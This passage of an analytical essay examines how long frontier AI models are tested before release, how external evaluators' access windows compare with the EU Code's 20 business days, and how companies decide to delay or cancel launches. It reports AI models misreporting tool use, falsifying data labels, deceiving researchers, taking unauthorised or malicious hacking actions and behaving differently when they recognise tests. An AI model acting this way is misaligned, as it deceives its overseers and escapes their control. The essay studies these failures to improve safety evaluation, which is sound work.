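If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. In experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A similar saving would cut the 15,000 trials in the earlier example to between 750 and 1,500. The saving may not hold for half-hour tasks, because the experiments used single answers from small models. Testers also need access to the model's internals.

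Progress has been slower on the related problem of producing realistic examples of a chosen misbehaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples a model until real examples appear and then trains a copy on them. If the misbehaviour occurs with probability p in each sample, finding one example takes 1/p samples on average, so the baseline needs the most samples for the rarest failures.

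OpenAI has tried to forecast a new model's misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts and the rates observed after release had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

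The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change since the previous model. They did better mainly where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues think most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. The limited size of a simulation is harder to fix. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

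### Work that more computers cannot shorten

If a failure appears only on the fifth day of continuous work, testers need five days to see it, however many copies they run. OpenAI reports that its long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or weeks, and that monitoring single actions is no longer enough to follow a whole run. In a 14-day window, testers could run a five-day test, allow two days for a repair and run the test again. If the failure took eight days to appear, they would not have time to finish a second run.

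Studies with human participants also take a long time. To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology, researchers give it to one group, limit another to ordinary online sources, and compare how well each completes safe stand-in tasks. The Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers may do best to run them periodically and apply the findings to representative models. A review will therefore often rely on a study of an older model, and someone has to judge whether the new model is similar enough for the findings to apply.

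Expert judgement is slow for a different reason. The Forum says one of the hardest parts of an assessment is deciding what score would mean a real reduction in the barriers to causing harm. A developer can hire more experts to read more transcripts at once, but the experts still have to work through any disagreement about what the transcripts mean.

Testers can build many new tests before the window opens, but sometimes they learn which tests they need only by seeing how the model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute built a test for GPT-6 Astra based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. When the institute reported these findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it was still running follow-up experiments on whether this affected the model's behaviour.

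A developer can save time by starting tests on an earlier checkpoint and then checking that later training changed little. According to the Forum, the techniques for that check are not yet reliable.

### What a clean result rules out

The 3/p rule also works in reverse. If testers run n trials and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n under the conditions they tested.

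OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce the last turn of each. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Zero cases in 54,218 tasks puts Astra's rate at that level below about 1 in 18,000, but only if the monitor would have caught every case and future tasks resemble these.

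Two other tests in the same system card show how much results depend on the test conditions. In one, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Astra never attacked that target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts. In the other, the UK institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to insert harmful code into outside projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

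The same model had failure rates of zero, 12% and 0.4% in broadly similar work. A developer that had run only the first test could have reported a perfect score, and more repetitions would not have changed it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its caveats about such results. The hacking test used only two planted services, and the company now warns that a zero on it does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

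### When the model recognises the test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to identify most of the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

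In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only the trials it doesn't recognise can reveal the failure. If it recognises 41% of them, the earlier example needs about 25,500 trials instead of 15,000. At 98.9%, it needs 1.36 million, which would take 142 days running 200 at a time. At 100%, no number of trials is enough. Real models may not be this bad, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works, or may not act on it if it does.

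Apollo Research, an external evaluator, had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

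Realistic tests help limit how often a model recognises that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, signs of such recognition appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But a test that is realistic enough for one model may not be for the next. In OpenAI's later replay of Codex tasks, evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of cases for Astra, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

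These measurements rely partly on models writing down what they notice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Counting these mentions cannot show whether the newer model noticed tests less often or noticed them just as often and left that out of its written reasoning.

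METR raises a similar worry about misbehaviour in general. Future models that misbehave less in tests may be better aligned or better at evading detection. METR says traditional pre-release testing cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Earlier in the year, METR had already tried another approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one fixed month. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release.

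Evidence from outside a model's own review can also change a developer's risk estimate. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Is a fixed length arbitrary?

None of this determines how many days a window should last. The chance of finding a rare failure rises smoothly with testing time, with no jump at day 14. A slightly improved model may need only a few days of automated tests, while a much more capable one may need a long human study. The Forum therefore says that testing windows should leave some flexibility for unexpected findings and expert consultation.

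A fixed review window also encourages developers to choose tests that fit within it. If every model gets 14 days, a 20-day test is easy to leave out, even if it is the test for the most dangerous failure.

A company free to stop testing whenever it likes will probably stop too soon. Suppose its testers think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and that each day of testing has a 20% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists. After three days of finding nothing, the chance that the model is flawed is still 34%. But the chance of finding the flaw on day four is only about 7%, so a manager could reasonably argue that another day of testing isn't worth the delay, and that argument gets stronger each day that nothing turns up. If testing continues for 14 days and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4%.

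A fixed window removes most of the incentive to stop testing early, because the company cannot begin the blocked use until the window ends. But the company could still test poorly, by running easy tests for 14 days or changing its scoring until the results look good. Some developers therefore preregister their assessments, writing down the methods and scoring rules before they begin. The Forum sees the value of this but warns that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. Developers could avoid much of this problem by publishing both the original plan and any changes to it.

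The need for flexibility is a good argument against a fixed maximum review window but a much weaker one against a fixed minimum, because unexpected findings usually call for more time. A minimum does waste some days when the tests are simple and finish early, which is a reason to exempt minor updates.

A developer can make the minimum window less arbitrary by starting with the slowest test it considers essential, then adding time for a repair and a second run of the test. If the test takes five days and the repair takes two, the total is 12 days, so a 14-day window would leave two days to set up the model and read transcripts.

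## How much time external evaluators have been given

Where the dates are public, external evaluators have rarely had more than three weeks with a model. A five-day test fits into a 14-day window if the testers have the model from the first day, as the developer's own staff usually do. External evaluators have to wait until the developer gives them access, and they work on whichever version it provides.

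Most of these dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which Michael Chen compiled in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. He listed only models with a specific or approximate testing duration.

### The published windows

Most entries in the table come from Chen's list. The GPT-5.5 dates come from a report by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks. The GPT-5.6 Sol row comes from METR, and the GPT-6 Astra row comes from OpenAI's system card. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and "UK institute" means the UK AI Security Institute. A dash marks a missing figure.

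| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access to the model | Time spent testing | Start of access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | — | About 10 weeks |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 28 August | 12 days | 15 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | 6 days | 9 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | — | Mostly one week | — |
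| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | — | — |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | — |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week | — | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | From 13 November or earlier | 8 days | At least 11 days |
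| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 24 January | — | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (2–9 April) | About 22 hours by hand, plus benchmarks | — |
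| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited release) | METR | — | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | — | — |

The only Google DeepMind model Chen lists is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. External evaluators of Anthropic's models mostly had about a week or less. These are too few cases to establish a trend for either company.

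In the most recent window, one of the shortest, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes the model as its first to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. But Apollo was testing the model's alignment, and the UK institute, which tested its hacking skills, may have had longer.

### Access, work and days before release

The length of a single evaluation can be measured in several ways. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI could truthfully claim that METR had access four weeks before release, while METR reported three weeks of work. Chen couldn't tell whether METR still had access on the day of release.

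The number of days before release usually makes an evaluation look longest, because it includes weekends and any time after the evaluator has finished. Time spent testing is a better guide to how thorough an evaluation was, but it can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says METR's work took 15 days, while METR says it took three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

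The number of days also doesn't measure how much work people did. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, during which three of its experts spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model, or a little over seven hours each on average. The evaluation also included automated benchmarks, but the conversations were the part where a specialist could follow up on a strange answer.

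The developer also needs time to act on what the evaluators find, and the dates suggest that there was little of it:

- METR finished testing o1-preview on a Monday, and OpenAI released it that Thursday.
- METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 came on a Friday, and the release was the following Thursday.
- The UK institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended on Thursday 20 November, if it counted calendar days. Anthropic released the model on the following Monday, with only one working day in between.

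Evaluators may well report serious findings as they find them, so these gaps don't prove that nobody had time to read the results. But they leave little time to fix a problem and test again.

### Which version the evaluators tested

Several of the tested models differed, or may have differed, from the released ones. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and ran its knowledge tests on the newer one, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Turning off the filters makes it easier to see what the model knows, but it makes the results weak evidence about how the public product will behave.

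METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes access to several checkpoints of the same model and gives results for the one that OpenAI identified as representative of the launch version. SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI for that identification.

An early checkpoint is sometimes a good choice, because evaluators can use it to build tests and find out which questions matter, and they may discover a problem while it is still easy for the developer to fix. But someone has to repeat the important tests on the final version. If that version arrives two days before release, a four-week access window may include only two days of testing on the model that customers get.

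### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their users or sabotage their work, decided that it could not reach a useful conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight weekdays before release. According to Chen, the system card doesn't state how long Apollo had access, and Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than the dates suggest.

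Apollo gave no formal assessment because, according to the system card passage Chen quotes, it expected that developing the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a LessWrong essay, instead attributes the lack of an assessment to the model's awareness that it was being tested.

These explanations are connected. When a model recognises an evaluator's tests, the evaluator has to build more realistic ones, and a review window of a few days will rarely be long enough for that.

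The problem was also foreseeable. Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous September and had already raised evaluation awareness as a reason to doubt the model's low deception rates, as Jacob Charnock and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Anthropic and Apollo therefore had about four months to prepare harder tests for the next models, though some of that work would still have needed the new model.

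Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. It had results from two government evaluators, the UK institute and CAISI, but its own formal tests were becoming less useful. The LessWrong essay points out that one experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a danger threshold of 100. Anthropic judged the model's autonomy mainly from a survey of 16 of its staff and from qualitative impressions. An independent opinion is more useful when a developer is relying on its employees' judgement, though Apollo's work on deception would not have answered the survey's question about autonomy.

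In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for treating Apollo's withdrawal as a procedural detail rather than a warning. He thought the company was right to release the model, but wrote that its process "is breaking down" and was not on track to get the answer reliably right for Opus 5. These views can both be correct, because the other evidence may have justified the release even though the missing assessment left a gap that would be serious with a more dangerous model.

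Apollo's refusal was more useful to readers than a vague reassurance would have been. In September it handled a similar problem differently, publishing its results for GPT-6 Astra with a warning that they proved little. Publishing the results lets other researchers examine the numbers, but it also makes it easier for someone to quote the low failure rates without the warning.

### The EU Code's 20 business days

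Both of the main reference points for these windows use 20 business days. One is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers the most capable general-purpose models.

The Code requires developers that sign it to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" only as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

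A developer that allows five days has therefore not automatically broken the Code, but it should be able to explain why five days was enough. The 20 days also include design and debugging, some of which an evaluator can do before it receives the model, so a developer could argue that ten days of preparation followed by ten days of access meets the standard. That argument seems fair for routine tests, but it is much less convincing when evaluators need to see the model before they know what to build, as with Opus 4.6.

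The 20-day passage applies to all evaluation teams, including the developer's own. A separate appendix requires independent external evaluations and applies the same standard of adequate time to those evaluators. The appendix has two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer has reported to the EU's AI Office. The new model must meet three conditions:

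- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This exception applies to one risk at a time. A developer whose model has improved only at hacking could skip external tests for biological weapons but would still need them for cyberattacks. A developer would find it hard to claim the exception for every risk if it advertises the model as its most capable yet.

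The second exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. The 20 days are for the search and don't count as testing time. The developer must then treat the lack of external testing as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception doesn't clearly cover an evaluator who accepts the job and then finds the time too short.

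### The AEF-1 standard

The other point of comparison is AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are independent evaluation organisations. Chen quotes its statement that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for the various stages of evaluating "substantially novel systems". This wording allows shorter evaluations of minor updates, and even of some new systems.

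The EU Code places duties on developers, whereas AEF-1 is a standard that evaluators adopt for their own work. An evaluator can't use AEF-1 to make a company grant more time, but can refuse the work, or do it and tell readers that the time was too short. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, promises to publish its access window for each assessment and to state when insufficient access is likely to have affected its judgement of the risk.

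### How the windows compare with 20 business days

OpenAI gave METR its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly 20 weekdays before release. No other window in the table with a named evaluator reaches 20 weekdays, and this one does only if counted from the first checkpoint to the release. METR's three weeks of work come to about 15 weekdays. The GPT-4o red teamers had much longer, but they tested successive snapshots of the model, and Chen inferred the ten weeks from the overall dates.

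Most of the other evaluators had far less time. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5, and the UK institute had at most five with Sonnet 4.5 before its release and three with Opus 4.6.

Not all of these windows were violations, since several predate both standards. The Code also calls for adequate external evaluation of each risk, which need not mean 20 days for every evaluator. Three days for the UK institute could be acceptable if another qualified team had four weeks on the same risk. Outsiders would need to know which evaluator covered which risk, and for how long, to check this.

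### What the table cannot show

The published windows may not be typical. Chen warns that many models were tested externally for undisclosed periods, and there is no obvious way to tell whether those were longer or shorter. Companies might be more willing to publish generous windows, but evaluators have a reason to mention short ones, because they need to explain the limits of their conclusions.

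Even a detailed report can omit how long the evaluator had access. METR's account of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation lists what OpenAI supplied, but not how long METR had the model. The table includes only one release from the second half of 2026, and a model's absence doesn't mean its developer kept the window secret.

Some external evaluators get no access to a model before its release. METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 after release, without any involvement from DeepSeek. Such tests can inform the public and other developers, but they come too late to affect the release.

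### Why the windows are short

Charnock and colleagues, who are outside researchers, give several reasons why a developer might prefer a short window. It fits more easily into a release schedule, takes up less staff time because employees have to supervise the evaluators, and still gives customers and governments some assurance. Deeper access also carries security risks, because an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its design. Finally, a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators will have tested the wrong version.

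The release schedule is probably the main reason evaluators get little time, because delays are expensive and giving more time to evaluators who start near the end of development can push back the launch. Anthropic came close to acknowledging this with Sonnet 4.5, when it described the external testing as having "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround". Schedule pressure is a reason to involve evaluators earlier rather than to give them less time.

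The staffing problem looks easier to solve. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use shared standards, so that they don't have to renegotiate the terms each time. For security, they recommend accounts that expire automatically and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without holding its weights. The security risk depends more on what evaluators can see than on how long they have, since one day with a model's internal activations would reveal more about its design than four weeks of ordinary conversation.

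The worry about testing an outdated version is harder to dismiss, since developers keep changing their models until shortly before release. But a developer could still give evaluators more than the last few days by providing an early checkpoint for several weeks, then reserving a shorter period for repeating the most important tests on the final version.

### What evaluators say they lose

Evaluators mainly complain that a short window limits them to the tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues write that one to three weeks is enough to run public benchmarks and try basic attacks, which will reveal obvious weaknesses, but usually not enough to design new methods, build tools suited to the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. METR made a similar point when it described its work on o3 and o4-mini as taking "only three weeks".

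INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating AI, advises evaluators with limited time and access to first work out which results would matter to a decision, according to a summary by UK AISI. This is sensible, but it favours risks that people already know to look for.

A longer window helps only if evaluators can use it. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so more days mean more expert hours. A small organisation with other models to test may not be able to keep the same staff on one evaluation for longer. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. The EU Code lists staffing, computing budgets and engineering support alongside time, and a developer that offered four weeks without the other three might get little more from the evaluation than if it had offered two.

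The kind of access can matter as much as its length. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to carry out steps in designing proteins that could have harmful uses. GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability, and another week with the same checkpoint would not have solved this. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version without the trained refusals. That version set a new record on a different task, designing genetic sequences that get past DNA suppliers' screening. The launch version refused this task outright, so SecureBio would not have discovered the model's ability by testing that version alone.

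Evaluators can test safeguards properly only once the developer has finished them, and by then the release is close. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best performers on the same test refuse more than 90%. Because the first release was limited, OpenAI could still act on that result before offering the model more widely.

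## What happens when the window ends

An external evaluator's warning can delay a model only if the rule for ending the review window allows it. The window can end on a set date, when the model meets stated conditions, or when named people decide it should.

The choice of how a review window ends matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as they were when Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. If the window expires automatically, the blocked use begins on schedule. If the rule requires an outside evaluator to find no serious deception, the model stays blocked until one does. If executives decide, the result depends on how they treat missing evidence.

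### How each exit rule fails

A rule that the restriction expires on a set date is the easiest to check, but it lets the blocked use begin whatever the tests found. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period works this way, as Amodei has described it. If testers discover on day 12 that a model hides its mistakes from supervisors, a manager who wants more time needs authority from another source, such as the company's safety framework. By then, engineers have probably scheduled experiments for the day the wait ends.

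A condition puts the burden on those who want to proceed, but the company usually wrote the condition and can rewrite it. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Some changes are reasonable, since a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company tends to discover this when a model is about to cross the threshold, which is also when it has the strongest commercial reason to change it. A company could freeze the conditions on the day the window opens and apply any revision only to the next model.

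Conditions can also be so loose that nobody needs to rewrite them. For example, almost any improvement would satisfy "until our safeguards improve."

Executives named to make the decision can respond to evidence that no rule anticipated, but they are also responsible for the launch schedule. If the company publishes only the decision, outsiders can't tell whether an executive who approved a model despite a worrying test found the evidence weak or the delay too expensive. A short statement of reasons would help, particularly if it recorded any objections from the company's safety staff.

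### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All three companies leave the final decision to their own leadership or internal bodies. They also revise their frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the categorical pledge to pause when safeguards lagged. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an unsigned and strongly critical account, a pause now requires the company's leaders to conclude both that Anthropic is leading the AI race and that the danger has become "material".

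OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to review test results and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it, but the decision stands unless the board acts.

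Google DeepMind's rule is less specific and does not name the person who approves a model. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a danger threshold can go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" approves its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

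### Clauses about rivals

Each framework has also contained a clause that lets the company do less if its competitors do less. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little when another is already creating the same risk. Anthropic goes further in version 3.0, arguing that a pause by one developer while careless ones carried on "could result in a world that is less safe".

OpenAI's clause has the most safeguards. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. But this last condition requires little if the rival has almost no protections. If every company adopted this clause,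 they could all gradually lower their protections to just above those of the least careful developer without breaking a promise.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 text lets the company make adoption of its own protocols depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but does not set out a test for when that would apply.

Anthropic's condition about leading the race is difficult to apply because companies keep their best models private for weeks or months. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if they are in the lead and the danger is material. Each has an unreleased model and suspects that the other's is better. Both can honestly conclude that they are behind, so neither pauses, even though they can't both be behind.

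A company could instead pause first and resume only if its rivals fail to follow. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends this kind of pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), with the company moving its capability researchers to alignment and product work. He thinks it may be easier to arrange than a promise to pause once others agree to, because a company can define its own pause around its existing teams. A conditional promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intend, which companies seldom do. Under Irving's plan, the company must still decide when its rivals have failed to follow, but it will already have paused, so uncertainty prolongs the pause.

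### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic made three separate decisions in 2026 that news reports often combined. Amodei described all three in his essay of 30 November, after the company had made them.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the company's explanation that training these models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that Anthropic may postpone the run again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

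The separate pause on general releases lasts until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse (misuse classifiers), and Amodei did not say how many weeks it would last. The limits on staff use of one model applied while testing and work on monitoring and controls continued.

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) distinguishes the pretraining delay from the paused launches. CyberScoop applied the six-week delay to a public release. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) correctly reports that Anthropic postponed training but also calls this a pause in the model's release. The difference is considerable, because a model whose pretraining starts in January may not be ready to release for months. The release of a finished model depends on the classifiers, so customers could wait much less or much more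 than six weeks for it.

Outsiders had little to compare these decisions with. Amodei's September essay had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but the only step Anthropic committed to take alone was admitting embedded evaluators, so no published rule required the November delay. Amodei also did not give the original start date for pretraining. A move from 20 November to 1 January would be six weeks, while a move from 1 November would be almost nine.

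One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a staff member would probably expose such a public deception. Nolan reports staffing changes that would be hard to explain as an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

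The delay seems to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is weak evidence of the delay's true cost, since the company had been public for less than two weeks and rumours about a breakthrough in its encryption research were circulating. Still, the delay is a less convincing sacrifice than it would have been if the share price had fallen.

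The release pause also raises the question of who can use the model in the meantime. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which is mostly wary of such pauses, allows that a large gap between internal and public models could reduce misuse for a while if defenders got to use the stronger ones. It adds that a filter can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting many defenders, whereas people who secure software need much the same help as people who attack it. A single standard for "misuse classifiers" may therefore be too loose for biology or too strict for security work, and it would be more informative for Anthropic to state a standard for each.

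Training pauses earlier in the year followed incidents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. After an incident, outsiders can ask about a specific failure when training resumes. For the November delay, they have only the company's word "satisfied", though Anthropic could still say before January what would satisfy it.

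### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, and a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to misbehave. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

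*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It is much weaker evidence of a working exit rule, because the quoted phrase doesn't specify the bar. The April 2025 framework sets its main thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. None of those measures how often a model deceives the people supervising it, so OpenAI may have applied a standard from outside that version of the framework.

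OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. About seven weeks had passed, long enough to retrain a model's behaviour and test it again. But the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" includes no score to compare with the later model's results. A reader with only that phrase and the press accounts of the failures can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or a lower one.

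| Decision | What was public beforehand | Condition for going ahead | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Amodei's September call for a slower pace | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress | The reasons, a minimum of six weeks and a January review |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | The same general call | Misuse classifiers reach a higher standard | That the existing classifiers fell short |
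| Anthropic limits one model internally | The same general call | More testing and stronger controls | That staff had restricted use of an unnamed model |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A framework, and a launch reportedly planned for October | An unspecified safety bar | That the model missed it, with press accounts of how |

### How often companies respond to evaluators

In these cases, companies acted on their own findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines what happens when the findings come from outside. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

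The researchers classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

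The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found little more from governments, with some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

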